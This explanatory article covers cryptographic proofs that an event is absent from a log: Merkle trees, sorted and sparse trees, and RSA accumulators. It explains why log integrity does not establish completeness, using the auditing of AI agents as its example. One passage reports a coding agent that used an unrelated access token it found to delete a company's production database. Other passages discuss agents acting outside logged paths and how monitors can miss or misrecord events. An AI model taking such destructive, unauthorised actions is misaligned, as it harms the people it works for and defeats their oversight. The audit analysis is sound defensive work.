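# Cryptographic proofs that an event is absent from a log, and what they show about whether it happened

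## What exactly is claimed when someone proves that an event is not in a log?

A log is a sequence of entries whose keeper may add new entries at the end but may not change, remove or reorder earlier ones. Businesses keep logs to comply with financial, medical and privacy rules, and investigators read them to find out what happened inside a system. Often investigators want to know what did not happen, for instance that nobody opened a certain patient's file.

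To make such a log hard to falsify, the keeper publishes a short cryptographic value that fixes every entry and its order up to a stated size. Anyone who holds that value can later detect a change. A log with such a published value is called a committed log. Some data structures also let the keeper give a short proof that no entry of a given kind is among those fixed, called a proof of absence, non-membership proof or non-inclusion proof. This proof covers only the log's contents. Whether it is also evidence that an event didn't happen depends on how events were recorded, which the mathematics doesn't cover.

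Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a program in which a language model can take actions by calling tools, which are functions that search files, query a database or send an email. The company's software logs each tool call as one entry. One day's log has eight entries: (1) `read_file`, (2) `query_database`, (3) `create_ticket`, (4) `list_files`, (5) `send_email`, (6) `query_database`, (7) `write_file`, (8) `run_tests`. That evening a customer asks whether the agent called `delete_database`.

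### Fixing a log with one short value

A cryptographic hash function takes data of any length and always returns the same short, fixed-length value for the same data. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes. The function is useful because nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same output. That judgement rests on present knowledge and could turn out wrong. Cox (2019) recalls in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* that SHA-1 was a reasonable hash function in 1995, but in 2017 researchers showed a practical way to produce two messages with the same SHA-1 hash.

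A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. Suppose the company gives the customer the hash of a file today and the file itself next month. If she hashes the file and gets the same value, she has the file that the company committed to, because nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash.

One hash over the whole day's log would commit the company to all eight entries, but the customer would need the whole log to check it, even if they cared about only one entry. Some older designs use a hash chain, in which each new value is the hash of the previous value joined to the new entry. A chain also fixes the order of the entries, but a proof about one entry must still account for every entry that came after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009) report in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that in a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that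 a randomly chosen event is present. Their prototype, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed 3 KB.

### Eight entries in a Merkle tree

The tree is a variant of the Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1979. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, define it exactly. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. Each entry gives a leaf, and each pair of neighbouring hashes gives a node one level up:

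```
leaf:   h5  = H(0x00 ‖ entry 5)
node:   h56 = H(0x01 ‖ h5 ‖ h6)
```

The first byte differs between leaves and nodes so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry. For the agent's day the result looks like this:

```
                     root
                /            \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
      h12       h34        h56       h78
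     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The root hash is 32 bytes long and depends on every byte of all eight entries and on their order. If someone alters entry 3, h3 changes, and with it h34, h1234 and the root. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the tree is lopsided, but its shape depends only on that number, so two people who hold the same log always compute the same root.

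When the day ends, the company digitally signs and publishes a tree head, which contains the number of entries, the root hash and the time. Because of the signature, the company can't disown the root later. The commitment covers only the entries counted in the tree head, so it doesn't include a call that becomes entry 9 a minute later. When the log has grown, a consistency proof (another short list of hashes) connects the old tree head to the new one.

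Now suppose that the customer wants to be sure that entry 5, the email, is in the log. The company sends her the entry and three hashes: h6, h78 and h1234. She computes the rest herself:

```
h5    = H(0x00 ‖ entry 5)
h56   = H(0x01 ‖ h5 ‖ h6)
h5678 = H(0x01 ‖ h56 ‖ h78)
root  = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678)
```

If the last value equals the root in the tree head, entry 5 is in the log, in fifth place. The three hashes are the inclusion proof. They don't need a signature because the tree head is already signed. To cheat, the company would have to find different data that produce the same root, which would require two different inputs with the same hash at some step.

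An inclusion proof holds one hash for each level below the root, so its length grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries. In a log of eight entries, a proof needs three hashes, or 96 bytes. In a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash.

### Why absence has no such proof

The customer asked about `delete_database`, and an inclusion proof can't show that this event is absent. The company can prove that an event is in the log by producing one matching entry, but no single leaf can establish that the entries at all eight positions fail to match.

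After checking the proof for entry 5, she has seen only that entry. The hash h6 covers one entry she has not seen, h78 covers two more, and h1234 covers another four. Unless she can guess one of those entries exactly, including its time and arguments, she cannot learn what it is from its hash. Any of the seven could be a call to `delete_database`, and the check would still succeed.

Knowing what she is looking for does not help her. The tree keeps entries in order of arrival, so a deletion could be anywhere, and the company has no single leaf it could open to show that something else occupies its place. Structures with short proofs of absence avoid this problem by arranging entries by key. *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) rates proof of inclusion as efficient and proof of non-inclusion as "Impractical" for a log like the agent's. It rates both as efficient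 for a "verifiable map", in which the key determines the leaf.

Proving absence is impractical here but possible, because the company can give the customer all eight entries. She then rebuilds the root from them, using a procedure that Laurie and colleagues describe, compares it with the tree head, and reads through the list. If the two match and she finds no call to `delete_database`, she has a proof of absence, but it is as long as the log. That is manageable for eight entries, but for a million entries of one kilobyte each, the proof would be a gigabyte, compared with 640 bytes for a proof of presence. It would also show her every email the agent had sent.

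A client who wants proof that an entry is absent cannot rely on the server's word. In Certificate Transparency, a client may ask for an inclusion proof by sending the hash of an entry, and the server may reply with the error `hashUnknown`. Laurie and colleagues note that this error can have an innocent cause, since the machine that answered may lag behind the log's other machines, or the log may have accepted a certificate and not yet merged it into the tree. In either case, the client receives nothing to check against a root hash. The log server that Cox describes has the same limitation. One query looks up the record for a key and another returns the proof for a record, so a client can verify a record that the server finds, but the server returns no proof when it finds none.

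### Four statements that sound alike

"The log shows that the agent did not delete the database" may mean any of the following.

1. A search of the log for `delete_database` returned nothing.
2. No entry that matches `delete_database` is in the log that this tree head fixes.
3. No call to `delete_database` passed the recording point, the place where the company's software observes a tool call and turns it into an entry.
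4. The event did not happen: the agent did not delete the database, through that tool or by any other route.

Each is a stronger claim than the one before it, and each step up needs something that the previous one did not.

Cryptography is needed to get from an empty search result to proof that an event is absent from the committed log. An empty result may come from a stale index, a misspelt query or a dishonest server. A proof that covers all eight leaves removes these doubts, and the customer can check it without trusting the company. The proof holds only for the eight entries under this tree head, and only if the company has shown everyone the same tree head. It also holds only for the condition she tested. If the agent dropped the database by running a shell command, and the log holds an entry for that command, a test for the tool name `delete_database` will miss it.

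More hashing can't show that an event missing from the log never reached the recording point. For that, she has to trust the recording point to write an entry, with the right name, for every call that reaches it. Crosby and Wallach treat the machine that keeps the log as wholly untrusted, but they have to trust the clients, the programs that report events, while those programs insert an event. Once a client has inserted an event correctly, nobody can hide or alter it undetected. This guarantee doesn't cover events that a client never reports, and the threats they list include insiders who want to "perform unlogged activities". In the example, the client is the company's own agent software.

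Phrases like "tamper-proof log" blur two properties, integrity and completeness. Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the keeper committed to them. Completeness means that the software recorded every event of the stated kind. Financial auditors make a similar distinction. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites the auditing standard ISA 315, which separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books record every event).

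Zhao also proves that a log's integrity does not establish its completeness, and the argument applies to the agent's log. Suppose the agent makes eight calls in a day and the software logs all eight. Now suppose it also makes a ninth call, to `delete_database`, which the software leaves out. Both cases produce the same eight entries, and therefore the same root and tree head. A customer who sees only these must give the same answer in both cases. Since "no deletion" would be right in the first case but wrong in the second, she can be sure of avoiding error only by leaving the question open. More signatures would not help, nor would an outside party that stores every tree head, since it would store the same ones either way. She needs a record that differs between the two cases, such as one that the database server writes itself.

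An experiment by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, found this gap in running software. A hash chain protected the log that an agent's surrounding software kept about itself. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the experimenters injected, while a log kept outside that software flagged all of them.

People can also make the opposite mistake and read a missing entry as evidence of guilt. Zhao gives a teaching example, with invented records, in which company policy requires a person's recorded approval for every external email with an attachment. One email has no approval on record, but the approval server lost its log for that hour during a storage migration. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the approval may have been in the lost log.

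The remaining step, from the recording point to the world, requires recording to cover every route by which the event could have happened. In another part of the same invented case, the agent's log is signed and chained, passes verification, and lists three external emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, shows four from the agent's account. Zhao gives three possible explanations, and the log alone is not enough to determine which is correct. If the log dropped an entry, the recording point failed. If the agent sent the email outside its logged path, the recording point may have worked perfectly. If a person was using the agent's account, the agent's log was complete.

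Databases are sometimes deleted in unexpected ways. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported. The company's founder, Crane (2026), writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains. The agent used it to send a single web request from the command line to the company's cloud provider, Railway, calling an operation named `volumeDelete`. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and called the provider's interface directly, and says Railway has since recovered the data.

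Suppose that PocketOS had kept a committed log of tool calls like the one in the example. The log might have recorded the request as a shell command, in which case a proof that no entry names `delete_database` would have been valid but irrelevant to whether the database was deleted. If the database tool had been the only one writing entries, the log would have held no trace of the request, and the first three statements would have been true on the day the database was deleted. Establishing the fourth would have required a record kept by Railway, or a setup in which every request to the database had to pass a recording point. Zhao likewise says that an auditor who has matched the agent's log against an independent record still cannot show that no action bypassed every recorded path.

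## Why does a missing entry, on its own, prove so little?

Suppose the company's agent did call `delete_database` that day, and the customer still finds no entry for the call. Any of the following could be the reason:

- The logging software never observed the route that the call took.
- The software observed the call but lost the entry, because events arrived too fast or the machine crashed.
- A filter discarded the entry to save storage.
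- The entry expired under a retention rule, which deletes entries after a set time.
- The entry is in the log, but the search missed it.
- The company found the entry and kept it back.

How much the customer learns from finding nothing depends on how likely these failures are, and engineers have measured some of them.

### Events that never become entries

A log can hold only what software observes, through code that engineers call instrumentation. *ExecWeave* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents do, grants that a well-instrumented application can put almost any fact into its own trace. But if a tool or process has no instrumentation, the application's trace can't establish what that tool or process did to the machine, so *ExecWeave* adds an independent observer in the operating system.

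Such an observer has gaps too. Programs make system calls to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files or connections, and Linux 6.14 has 407 of these calls. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) examined systems that record kernel activity so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. One of them, eAudit, watches 81 system calls, and another, ConProv, watches nine kernel interfaces. Houssel and colleagues found no tool that verifies that the calls or interfaces it watches are enough for a complete record. A different design compares periodic snapshots of the file system, so an attacker who acts between two snapshots may leave no evidence.

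Software can also observe an event and then lose it. The observing code usually puts events in a buffer, a fixed amount of memory that a second program empties. *WOOTdroid* (2026), a paper on a tracer for Android phones, describes a common design in which new events silently overwrite older ones if the second program falls behind. *Ellipsis* (2022) reports a test of the standard Linux audit system on a quadcopter's control software, which repeats its main task hundreds of times a second. The audit system lost events at every rate tested above 100 repetitions a second because its buffer overflowed.

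Houssel and colleagues measured loss by opening 50,000 web connections, writing 50,000 files and running a trivial program 50,000 times, then counting how many of these events each system recorded. The four systems that assemble events into a graph lost 90 to 100% in most of these tests, while eAudit, which writes a plain stream of events, lost none. These were stress tests on default settings, so a quieter machine would probably lose less. The loss figures also include events missing for any reason. Even so, heavy loss can be hard to notice from the output. One system, CamFlow, lost about 96% of the file events but produced a graph with 192,000 nodes.

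*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested whether an AI agent's log stays complete under load. In Jing's system, a policy gate stands between the agent and the operating system, and the software appends a record of each decision, execution, receipt and close-out to one file. When actions ran one after another, the file held all four records for every action. When several programs wrote to the file at once, it lost 9.66% of records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight.

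Jing then added a file lock, which makes each program wait its turn, and forced every write onto the disk before the program continued. The loss fell to zero in five repetitions at each number of writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The study is a single-author preprint based on one Windows machine, and other software will have different loss rates. But it shows that a log can pass a test at low load and lose almost a third of its records at high load.

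Crashes cause a similar loss. Many programs hand log entries to a background task so that logging doesn't slow them down, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a crash can then destroy the last batch of entries. If an agent's action crashes the machine, the entry for that action is among those most likely to be lost.

Other entries are missing because the system deliberately discards them. Large firms trace each request through all the services that handle it, which produces more data than they want to store, so they usually keep only a sample. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one e-commerce system at Alibaba generates about 20 pebibytes of traces a day, or more than 20 million gigabytes. According to *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022), the tracing tool Jaeger keeps 0.1% of requests by default, and some production systems keep as few as 0.001%.

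Sampling rules can favour traces likely to matter, but nobody knows in advance which ones those will be. Alibaba combined such rules with random sampling, and 27.17% of its analysts' trace queries over 30 days in early 2024 still found nothing because the system had discarded the trace. Purely random sampling is worse for anyone looking for a rare event. *Gleaner* (2026) describes a benchmark system in which about a quarter of the paths that requests can take account for 82.3% of all traces, so a random sample consists mostly of routine requests. If the deletion succeeded, a rule that keeps failed requests would not help the customer.

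An entry may be missing because a retention rule removed it. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Agentverse, a platform that hosts AI agents, where developers can see only a rolling window of recent log output and have no searchable history. Once the window has moved on, developers will find no entry for an earlier action, whether or not the agent took it.

### Entries that the reader never sees

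Even if an entry survives all this, a search can miss it. Jing's software silently skips malformed lines when it reads the log, so nobody learns of them unless a separate check counts them. Public search services for website certificates also miss entries.

An attacker can also make an entry misleading. Houssel and colleagues note that 282 of the 407 Linux system calls take at least one argument from memory that the calling program can still change. If a monitor reads a harmless file's name from that memory and the program changes the name before the kernel uses it, the log will contain the wrong name. A search for the file the program actually opened will then find nothing.

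The keeper may also lie, or hand over only seven of eight entries. Rebuilding the root from the full log exposes this, but not an entry that the software lost or filtered out before the commitment. If an entry has expired since the commitment, the company can't produce it, so the customer at least learns that there is an entry she can't read.

### How far silence should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks at the log, that the agent deleted the database. Let m be the probability that a deletion would leave no entry for the customer to find. Assume the log never contains a false report of a deletion, so if no deletion happened, she is certain to find no entry.

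She can then find nothing in two ways. Either the deletion happened and left no visible entry, which has probability p × m, or it did not happen, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that it happened, given that she found nothing, is the first of these divided by their sum:

```
P(deletion | no entry) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)
```

Take p = 10%, and imagine 1,000 days like this one, with a deletion on 100 of them.

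- If m = 5%, the log misses 5 of the 100 deletions. The customer finds nothing on those 5 days and on the 900 days without a deletion, so the probability of a deletion is 5/905, or about 0.55%.
- If m = 50%, the log misses 50 deletions, and the probability is 50/950, or about 5.3%.
- If m = 100%, the log misses all 100, and the probability is 100/1,000. It is still 10%.

The rule is simpler when stated in odds, because finding no entry multiplies the odds of a deletion by m. If p = 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a log that misses one deletion in twenty (m = 0.05) reduces them to 1 to 180.

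The measured loss rates can stand in for m to give a sense of scale, again with p = 10%:

| Source of the loss rate | m | Probability of a deletion after finding no entry |
|---|---|---|
| Jing, two writers | 9.66% | 1.1% |
| Jing, eight writers | 31.32% | 3.4% |
| Houssel and colleagues, ConProv | more than 97% | more than 9.7% |
| *The Benefit of Hindsight*, Jaeger's default sampling | 99.9% | 9.99% |

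These figures treat the deletion as an average event, but it may not be one, because the chance of losing a record depends on what else the machine is doing at that moment. Keeping several records of the same action can also make it much less likely that all of them are lost. Each action in Jing's system should leave four records, and if each had an independent 31.32% chance of loss, all four would be lost only about 1% of the time. But the losses are probably not independent, because the software writes the four records under much the same conditions.

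The company's motive to hide a deletion affects m more than system load does, because m is the chance of finding no entry *if the deletion happened*. Suppose the company's log captures 99.9% of tool calls on ordinary days, but the company would remove any entry showing that its agent had destroyed a customer's data before it published the tree head. Then m is close to 100%, however complete the log is on ordinary days. When the suspect controls the log and would remove the entry, a missing entry is not evidence for or against the deletion. A customer should keep the estimate they started with, whether it was 10% or 50%.

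A visible gap in a log is different evidence from a log that looks normal and records no deletion. Suppose a deletion happens on 100 of 1,000 days, and an hour of the log is missing on 20% of those days, because someone is covering up the deletion, but on only 2% of the other days. Then 20 days with a deletion and 18 without one will have a gap, so a gap raises the probability of a deletion from 10% to about 53%. If gaps come from storage faults that are equally common on both kinds of day, the probability stays at 10%. An investigator has to know that there is a gap to reason this way, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises developers to record missing events as failures.

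### Silence in court and in an audit

Courts have long had to decide what a missing record is worth. In US federal courts the question falls under the rules on hearsay, which is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Courts normally exclude hearsay. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for records that an organisation keeps as a regular practice, if someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time. Rule 803(7) covers the absence of an entry from such records. In the text printed by the U.S. Congress, a party may use the absence if:

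- the party offers it to prove that the matter did not occur or exist;
- the organisation regularly kept a record for matters of that kind;
- the opponent does not show that the source of the information or other circumstances "indicate a lack of trustworthiness".

That wording remains current. A U.S. Supreme Court order (2026) amends only Rule 801, effective 1 December 2026, and the evidence-rule proposals in the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules Published for Public Comment through February 15, 2027* (2026) concern Rules 104 and 902.

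The legal treatise section *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records* gives the example of a stolen rental car. The prosecution has to show that no legitimate customer had rented the car at the time, and a witness may testify that a search of the company's computer found no rental. This is persuasive because a rental firm has strong reasons to record every rental. In Bayesian terms, m is small, which is roughly what the second condition of Rule 803(7) requires. The third condition lets the opponent argue that m is large in this case, for instance because the party offering the log also controlled it. A log that keeps one request in a thousand would have trouble meeting the second condition.

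The rule covers only whether the court may hear the evidence, not how much weight it deserves. It also requires the opponent to show that the evidence is untrustworthy. If the AI company offered its own log to show that its agent deleted nothing, the customer would have to find the weakness in a recording system she has probably never seen.

For public records, a separate rule, 803(10), requires testimony or a certificate that a "diligent search" did not find the record, as set out in the U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*. North Carolina has rules with the same two numbers, and UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)* opens by asking whether nobody uses them if no criminal appeal in the state cites either one. The lack of citations doesn't prove that, because trial courts can apply a rule many times without any appeal mentioning it, and appeal decisions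 are not a regularly kept record of what trial judges do.

Auditors deal with the same problem by separately testing occurrence, the claim that the recorded events happened, and completeness, the claim that the books leave no events out. *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* (2019), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's current standard on assessing the risk of misstatement, lists both claims. It applies to audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2021, according to the International Federation of Accountants.

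Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor can pick a sale from the books and look for the delivery note. To test completeness, the auditor starts with a delivery note and looks for the sale in the books. An auditor who checks only the sales in the books, however carefully, cannot find a sale that is missing from them.

Zhao applies this to AI agents with a rule for auditing claims that every action met a policy. An auditor may count a missing approval as a violation only if the record that should hold it was complete for the relevant period. Without that assurance or proof of some other violation, the claim is "undecidable", and the auditor must name the missing record.

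## How can a short proof show that one item is absent from a committed set?

The agent's log has no short proof of absence because it keeps entries in order of arrival. A set arranged by key can have one because each possible member could be in only one place, and the customer has to check only that place.

Suppose that every evening the company commits to the set of customer numbers whose files its agent opened that day. One day the set is 12, 25, 31, 47, 58, 63, 77 and 90, and customer 50 wants proof that her number isn't in it. Assume for now that the set matches the log.

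### Two neighbours in a sorted list

The company sorts the numbers and makes them the leaves of a Merkle tree like the one for the agent's log. Number 47 is then the fourth leaf and 58 the fifth. To prove that 50 is absent, the company sends the customer 47, 58 and four hashes: h3, h12, h6 and h78. She computes the rest:

```
h4    = H(0x00 ‖ 47)               h5    = H(0x00 ‖ 58)
h34   = H(0x01 ‖ h3 ‖ h4)          h56   = H(0x01 ‖ h5 ‖ h6)
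h1234 = H(0x01 ‖ h12 ‖ h34)        h5678 = H(0x01 ‖ h56 ‖ h78)

root  = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678)
```

If the result equals the published root, both numbers are in the tree. The order in which she joined the hashes also gives their positions. 47 is the last leaf of the left half and 58 is the first leaf of the right half, so no leaf lies between them. If the leaves are in ascending order, 50 could only be between 47 and 58, so it is absent. The same proof covers every number from 48 to 57. In a set of about a million members (2²⁰), such a proof needs at most 38 hashes, or 1,216 bytes.

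The method comes from the management of digital certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a certain person or website. The organisation that issues a certificate, called a certificate authority, has to revoke it if, for example, someone steals the private key. Traditionally, the authority publishes a signed list of all revoked certificates, and users have to download the whole list to check a single certificate. *On certificate revocation and validation* (Kocher, 1998) describes an alternative, the certificate revocation tree. A tree issuer compiles the revocations into a Merkle tree, and confirmation issuers hand out the parts that users need.

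Kocher's patent, *Apparatus and method for demonstrating and confirming the status*, makes each leaf a range between two neighbouring numbers, so one leaf is enough. The company would open the leaf 47–58, which shows that both ends are present and every number strictly between them is absent. Markers before the first number and after the last cover numbers such as 5 or 95, so eight numbers give nine ranges. The tree issuer signs the root. Confirmation issuers sign nothing, need no private key, and can't prove a false answer. Users still have to trust the tree issuer to build the tree correctly.

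### When the list is out of order

The customer has seen two leaves and can't tell whether the others are in order. Suppose the agent did open file 50, and the company builds its tree from this list:

```
12, 25, 31, 47, 58, 63, 77, 90, 50
```

Since 47 and 58 are still neighbours, the company can prove to customer 50 that her number is absent. It can also open the ninth leaf and prove to a regulator that 50 is present. Both proofs verify against the same root. Storing ranges in the leaves doesn't prevent this, because a dishonest issuer can include 47–58 and 50–58 as two separate leaves.

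Buldas, Laud and Lipmaa, in *Accountable Certificate Management using Undeniable Attestations*, described this weakness in 2000 and wrote that nobody had known of a weakness in revocation trees before. A customer can rule it out by rebuilding the tree from the full list, but then the proof is as long as the set.

In *Eliminating counterevidence with applications to accountable certificate management*, the fuller version of their work, Buldas, Laud and Lipmaa (2002) explain why this matters in court. A judge can't safely rely on a proof that a certificate was valid if the authority could produce an equally good proof that it wasn't. Contracts can also outlive the authority, and nobody can sue a bankrupt authority for cheating. Buldas and his colleagues therefore call a scheme undeniable if nobody can in practice produce a root, an item, and valid proofs of both the item's presence and its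 absence. This definition lets the attacker choose the root, so it covers a company that builds its tree dishonestly. The sorted Merkle tree is safe only if the root comes from a properly sorted list.

Their solution is a search tree, in which every node holds a number. All numbers in its left branch are smaller and all numbers in its right branch are larger. The eight customer numbers could form this tree:

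```
              47
            /    \
          25      63
         /  \    /  \
       12   31  58   77
                       \
                        90
```

Each node's hash covers its own number as well as the hashes of its two children. The word nil stands for a missing child:

```
s58  = H(nil ‖ 58 ‖ nil)
s63  = H(s58 ‖ 63 ‖ s77)
root = H(s25 ‖ 47 ‖ s63)
```

To show that 50 is absent, the company sends the numbers 47, 63 and 58 and the hashes s25 and s77. The customer recomputes the root and follows the search. Since 50 is larger than 47, she must go right. It is smaller than 63, so she must go left, and smaller than 58, so she must go left again. There is no child there, so 50 is not in the tree.

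Suppose the company hides 50 underneath 12 and tries to prove that it is present. The proof would have to go left at 47, and anyone checking it would reject it because 50 is larger than 47. Unless the company has found two inputs with the same hash, any two valid proofs about 50 under the same root must start at the same number and follow the same path to the same place, so they can't disagree about whether 50 is there. Buldas and colleagues use this argument to prove that anyone who can produce contradictory answers can also break the hash function.

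The company can still leave 50 out, or put it where no valid search will reach it. It can then prove that 50 is absent, but can't later prove that it is present under the same root. Undeniability therefore limits the company to one provable answer for each root, but that answer may be false if the set is incomplete.

Search trees can also become lopsided, which makes some searches and proofs longer, as Bauer points out in *Proofs of Zero Knowledge*. Crosby and Wallach, in *Super-Efficient Aggregating History-Independent Persistent Authenticated Dictionaries*, prevent this by using a hash of each key to set the height of its node. This keeps the tree roughly balanced and means each set has only one possible shape and root. If a set's author signs two different roots for the same snapshot, clients can detect the cheating by comparing them.

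### A leaf for every possible key

Another solution gives every possible key its own leaf, whether or not the key is in the set. Four-bit keys give 16 leaves, from 0000 to 1111. Each bit of a key determines one turn on the path down from the root, 0 for left and 1 for right. Suppose the set contains 0011, 0110 and 1100. Those three leaves hold a value that marks them as present, and the other 13 all hold the same empty value.

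To prove that 0101 is absent, the company opens its empty leaf and supplies the sibling at each of the four levels:

```
n010 = H(leaf 0100 ‖ leaf 0101)     sibling: leaf 0100, also empty
n01  = H(n010 ‖ n011)               sibling: n011, above 0110
n0   = H(n00 ‖ n01)                 sibling: n00, above 0011
root = H(n0 ‖ n1)                   sibling: n1, above 1100
```

If the root matches, the leaf for 0101 is empty. The company can't hide the key in another leaf, because the customer works out the path from the key. To prove that 0101 is both present and absent, the company would need the same leaf to be full and empty under one root, which again requires two inputs with the same hash. Bauer proves that such a tree is undeniable, as Buldas and colleagues define the term.

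In practice the key is usually the SHA-256 hash of the item, which has 256 bits. The tree then has 2²⁵⁶ leaves, far too many for any computer to store. Laurie and Kasper, in *Revocation Transparency*, call it a sparse Merkle tree and explain why it is still usable. Almost all leaves are empty, so almost all nodes just above them have the same hash, and the same is true at the next level:

```
E0 = the empty leaf
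E1 = H(E0 ‖ E0)
E2 = H(E1 ‖ E1)
```

Anyone can compute these default hashes, one for each level. The company stores only the nodes that it can't replace with a default. According to Bauer, that is fewer than two nodes per member.

Default hashes also shorten the proofs. A full path has 256 siblings of 32 bytes each, or 8 kB, according to *F-PKI* (2021), a proposal for managing web certificates. The company can leave out every default sibling, since the customer can compute it. *V'CER* (2022), a design for checking certificates in networks with little bandwidth, adds a 256-bit map showing which siblings were left out. On average, the number of siblings still included is about the base-2 logarithm of the number of members. For a million members, that is about 20 hashes plus the map, or about 672 bytes. Proofs of presence and absence have the same length.

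Hashing the keys spreads the members evenly, so the company doesn't have to rebalance the tree. Laurie and Kasper note that an attacker trying to lengthen proofs would have to find items whose hashes begin with the same bits. Many designs save more space by shrinking a branch with a single member to one leaf. *AlDBaran* (2025), a design for committing to the state of a blockchain, points out that several keys can then lead to the same leaf, so the leaf has to store its member's key. Otherwise, a customer whose path ended at an occupied leaf couldn't tell whether the member there was her.

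Hashed keys have disadvantages too. They scatter neighbouring numbers across the tree, so one proof no longer covers everything from 48 to 57. They also make the test exact to the last byte. The strings "50" and "050" have unrelated hashes, so a valid proof that "50" is absent would not rule out an entry that the company's software had written as "050".

A series of dated roots can show that a document was absent at a particular time. In *Authentic Time-Stamps for Archival Storage*, Oprea and Bowers give the example of a drug company that learns of a competitor's discovery and wants to backdate its own research papers. In their system, an organisation's server places a hash of each archived document in a similar tree and regularly deposits the root with an outside party. If a paper's place is empty under the March root, the company can't credibly claim that it archived the paper in February.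 The proof covers only that exact file, because an earlier draft would have a different hash.

### An accumulator with proofs of constant size

In the trees described so far, proofs grow slowly as the set grows. A cryptographic accumulator also commits to a set with one short value, but some accumulators have proofs whose length doesn't depend on the number of members. The RSA accumulator is one of these. To set it up, someone multiplies two large secret primes to get a number N, then publishes N and a base g. Every calculation below keeps only the remainder after division by N.

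Each member must be a prime number, so any other item must first be converted to a prime. *Asynchronous BFT Asset Transfer* (2024), a payment design that uses such an accumulator, does this with a function that always maps the same item to the same prime. Nobody can find two different items that the function maps to the same prime. The company multiplies its members' primes to get u and publishes A = g^u. If the members are 3, 5 and 7, then u = 105 and A = g^105.

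Proving that 5 is present is easy, because 105 = 5 × 21. The company sends w = g^21, and the customer checks that w^5 = A.

Proving that 11 is absent uses a fact from number theory. If a prime y doesn't divide u, there are whole numbers a and b for which au + by = 1, and a standard procedure called the extended Euclidean algorithm finds them. For u = 105 and y = 11, they are a = 2 and b = −19:

```
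2 × 105 − 19 × 11 = 210 − 209 = 1
```

The company sends a and B = g^b, and the customer checks that A^a × B^y equals g:

```
A^2 × B^11 = g^210 × g^(−209) = g
```

*Communication-efficient Certificate Revocation Management for Advanced Metering Infrastructure and IoT* (2019) uses these steps to show that a device's certificate is not on a revocation list. The company sends B instead of b because b can be about as long as u, which is about 32 megabytes for a million members of 256 bits each. B is never longer than N, and the company can always choose a value of a smaller than y.

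The method fails for a member such as 5. Both 105a and 5b are multiples of 5, so they can't add up to 1. A cheat could try to find a suitable B without using b, but suppose someone had a valid w and a valid pair of a and B for the same y. Since w^y = A, the customer's check becomes:

```
A^a × B^y = (w^a × B)^y = g
```

The cheater would then know a number whose y-th power is g. Under the strong RSA assumption, nobody can find such a root without knowing the factors of N, whatever y they choose. The argument works for any A, so publishing a dishonest A doesn't help a company cheat. *CompactChain* (2022), a blockchain design, likewise defines the accumulator as secure if nobody can feasibly find both kinds of proof for one element.

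Anyone who knows the factors can cheat easily. Take the tiny example N = 23 × 47 = 1,081 with g = 4. From the factors, a cheat can work out that g^253 = 1, so powers of g repeat every 253 steps. To "prove" that the member 5 is absent, they choose a = 0 and B = g^152. Then:

```
B^5 = g^760 = g^(3 × 253 + 1) = g
```

The check passes, and banning a = 0 wouldn't help because the same trick yields a suitable B for any a. Someone who holds the factors could also make proofs of presence for items that aren't in the set, as *An Overview of Cryptographic Accumulators* (2021) warns.

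The company therefore must not choose N alone and keep the factors. One solution is a trusted setup, in which someone generates N and then destroys the factors. *Distributed Security* (2026) notes that several parties can reduce the need for trust by generating N jointly, so that no single party learns the factors. Scaling Bitcoin's *Scalable drop in replacement for merkle trees* (2018) describes replacing arithmetic modulo N with class groups, which need no trusted setup. Class groups are mathematical structures whose number of elements is believed to be infeasible to compute.

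The same presentation puts an RSA proof of presence at about 3,000 bits, shorter than a Merkle proof once the set has more than about 4,000 members. These shorter proofs take more computation, which *Bilinear accumulators for cryptocurrency* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) lists among the main disadvantages of accumulators. Producing a proof of absence can be especially slow. According to *A Fully Dynamic Universal Accumulator*, the first scheme to combine both kinds of proof, by Li and colleagues, has no efficient way to make a proof of absence for a new element. *Strong Accumulators from Collision-Resistant Hashing* (Camacho, Hevia and colleagues, 2012) adds that the scheme relies on a trusted manager to update the accumulator correctly, and builds an alternative from hash functions.

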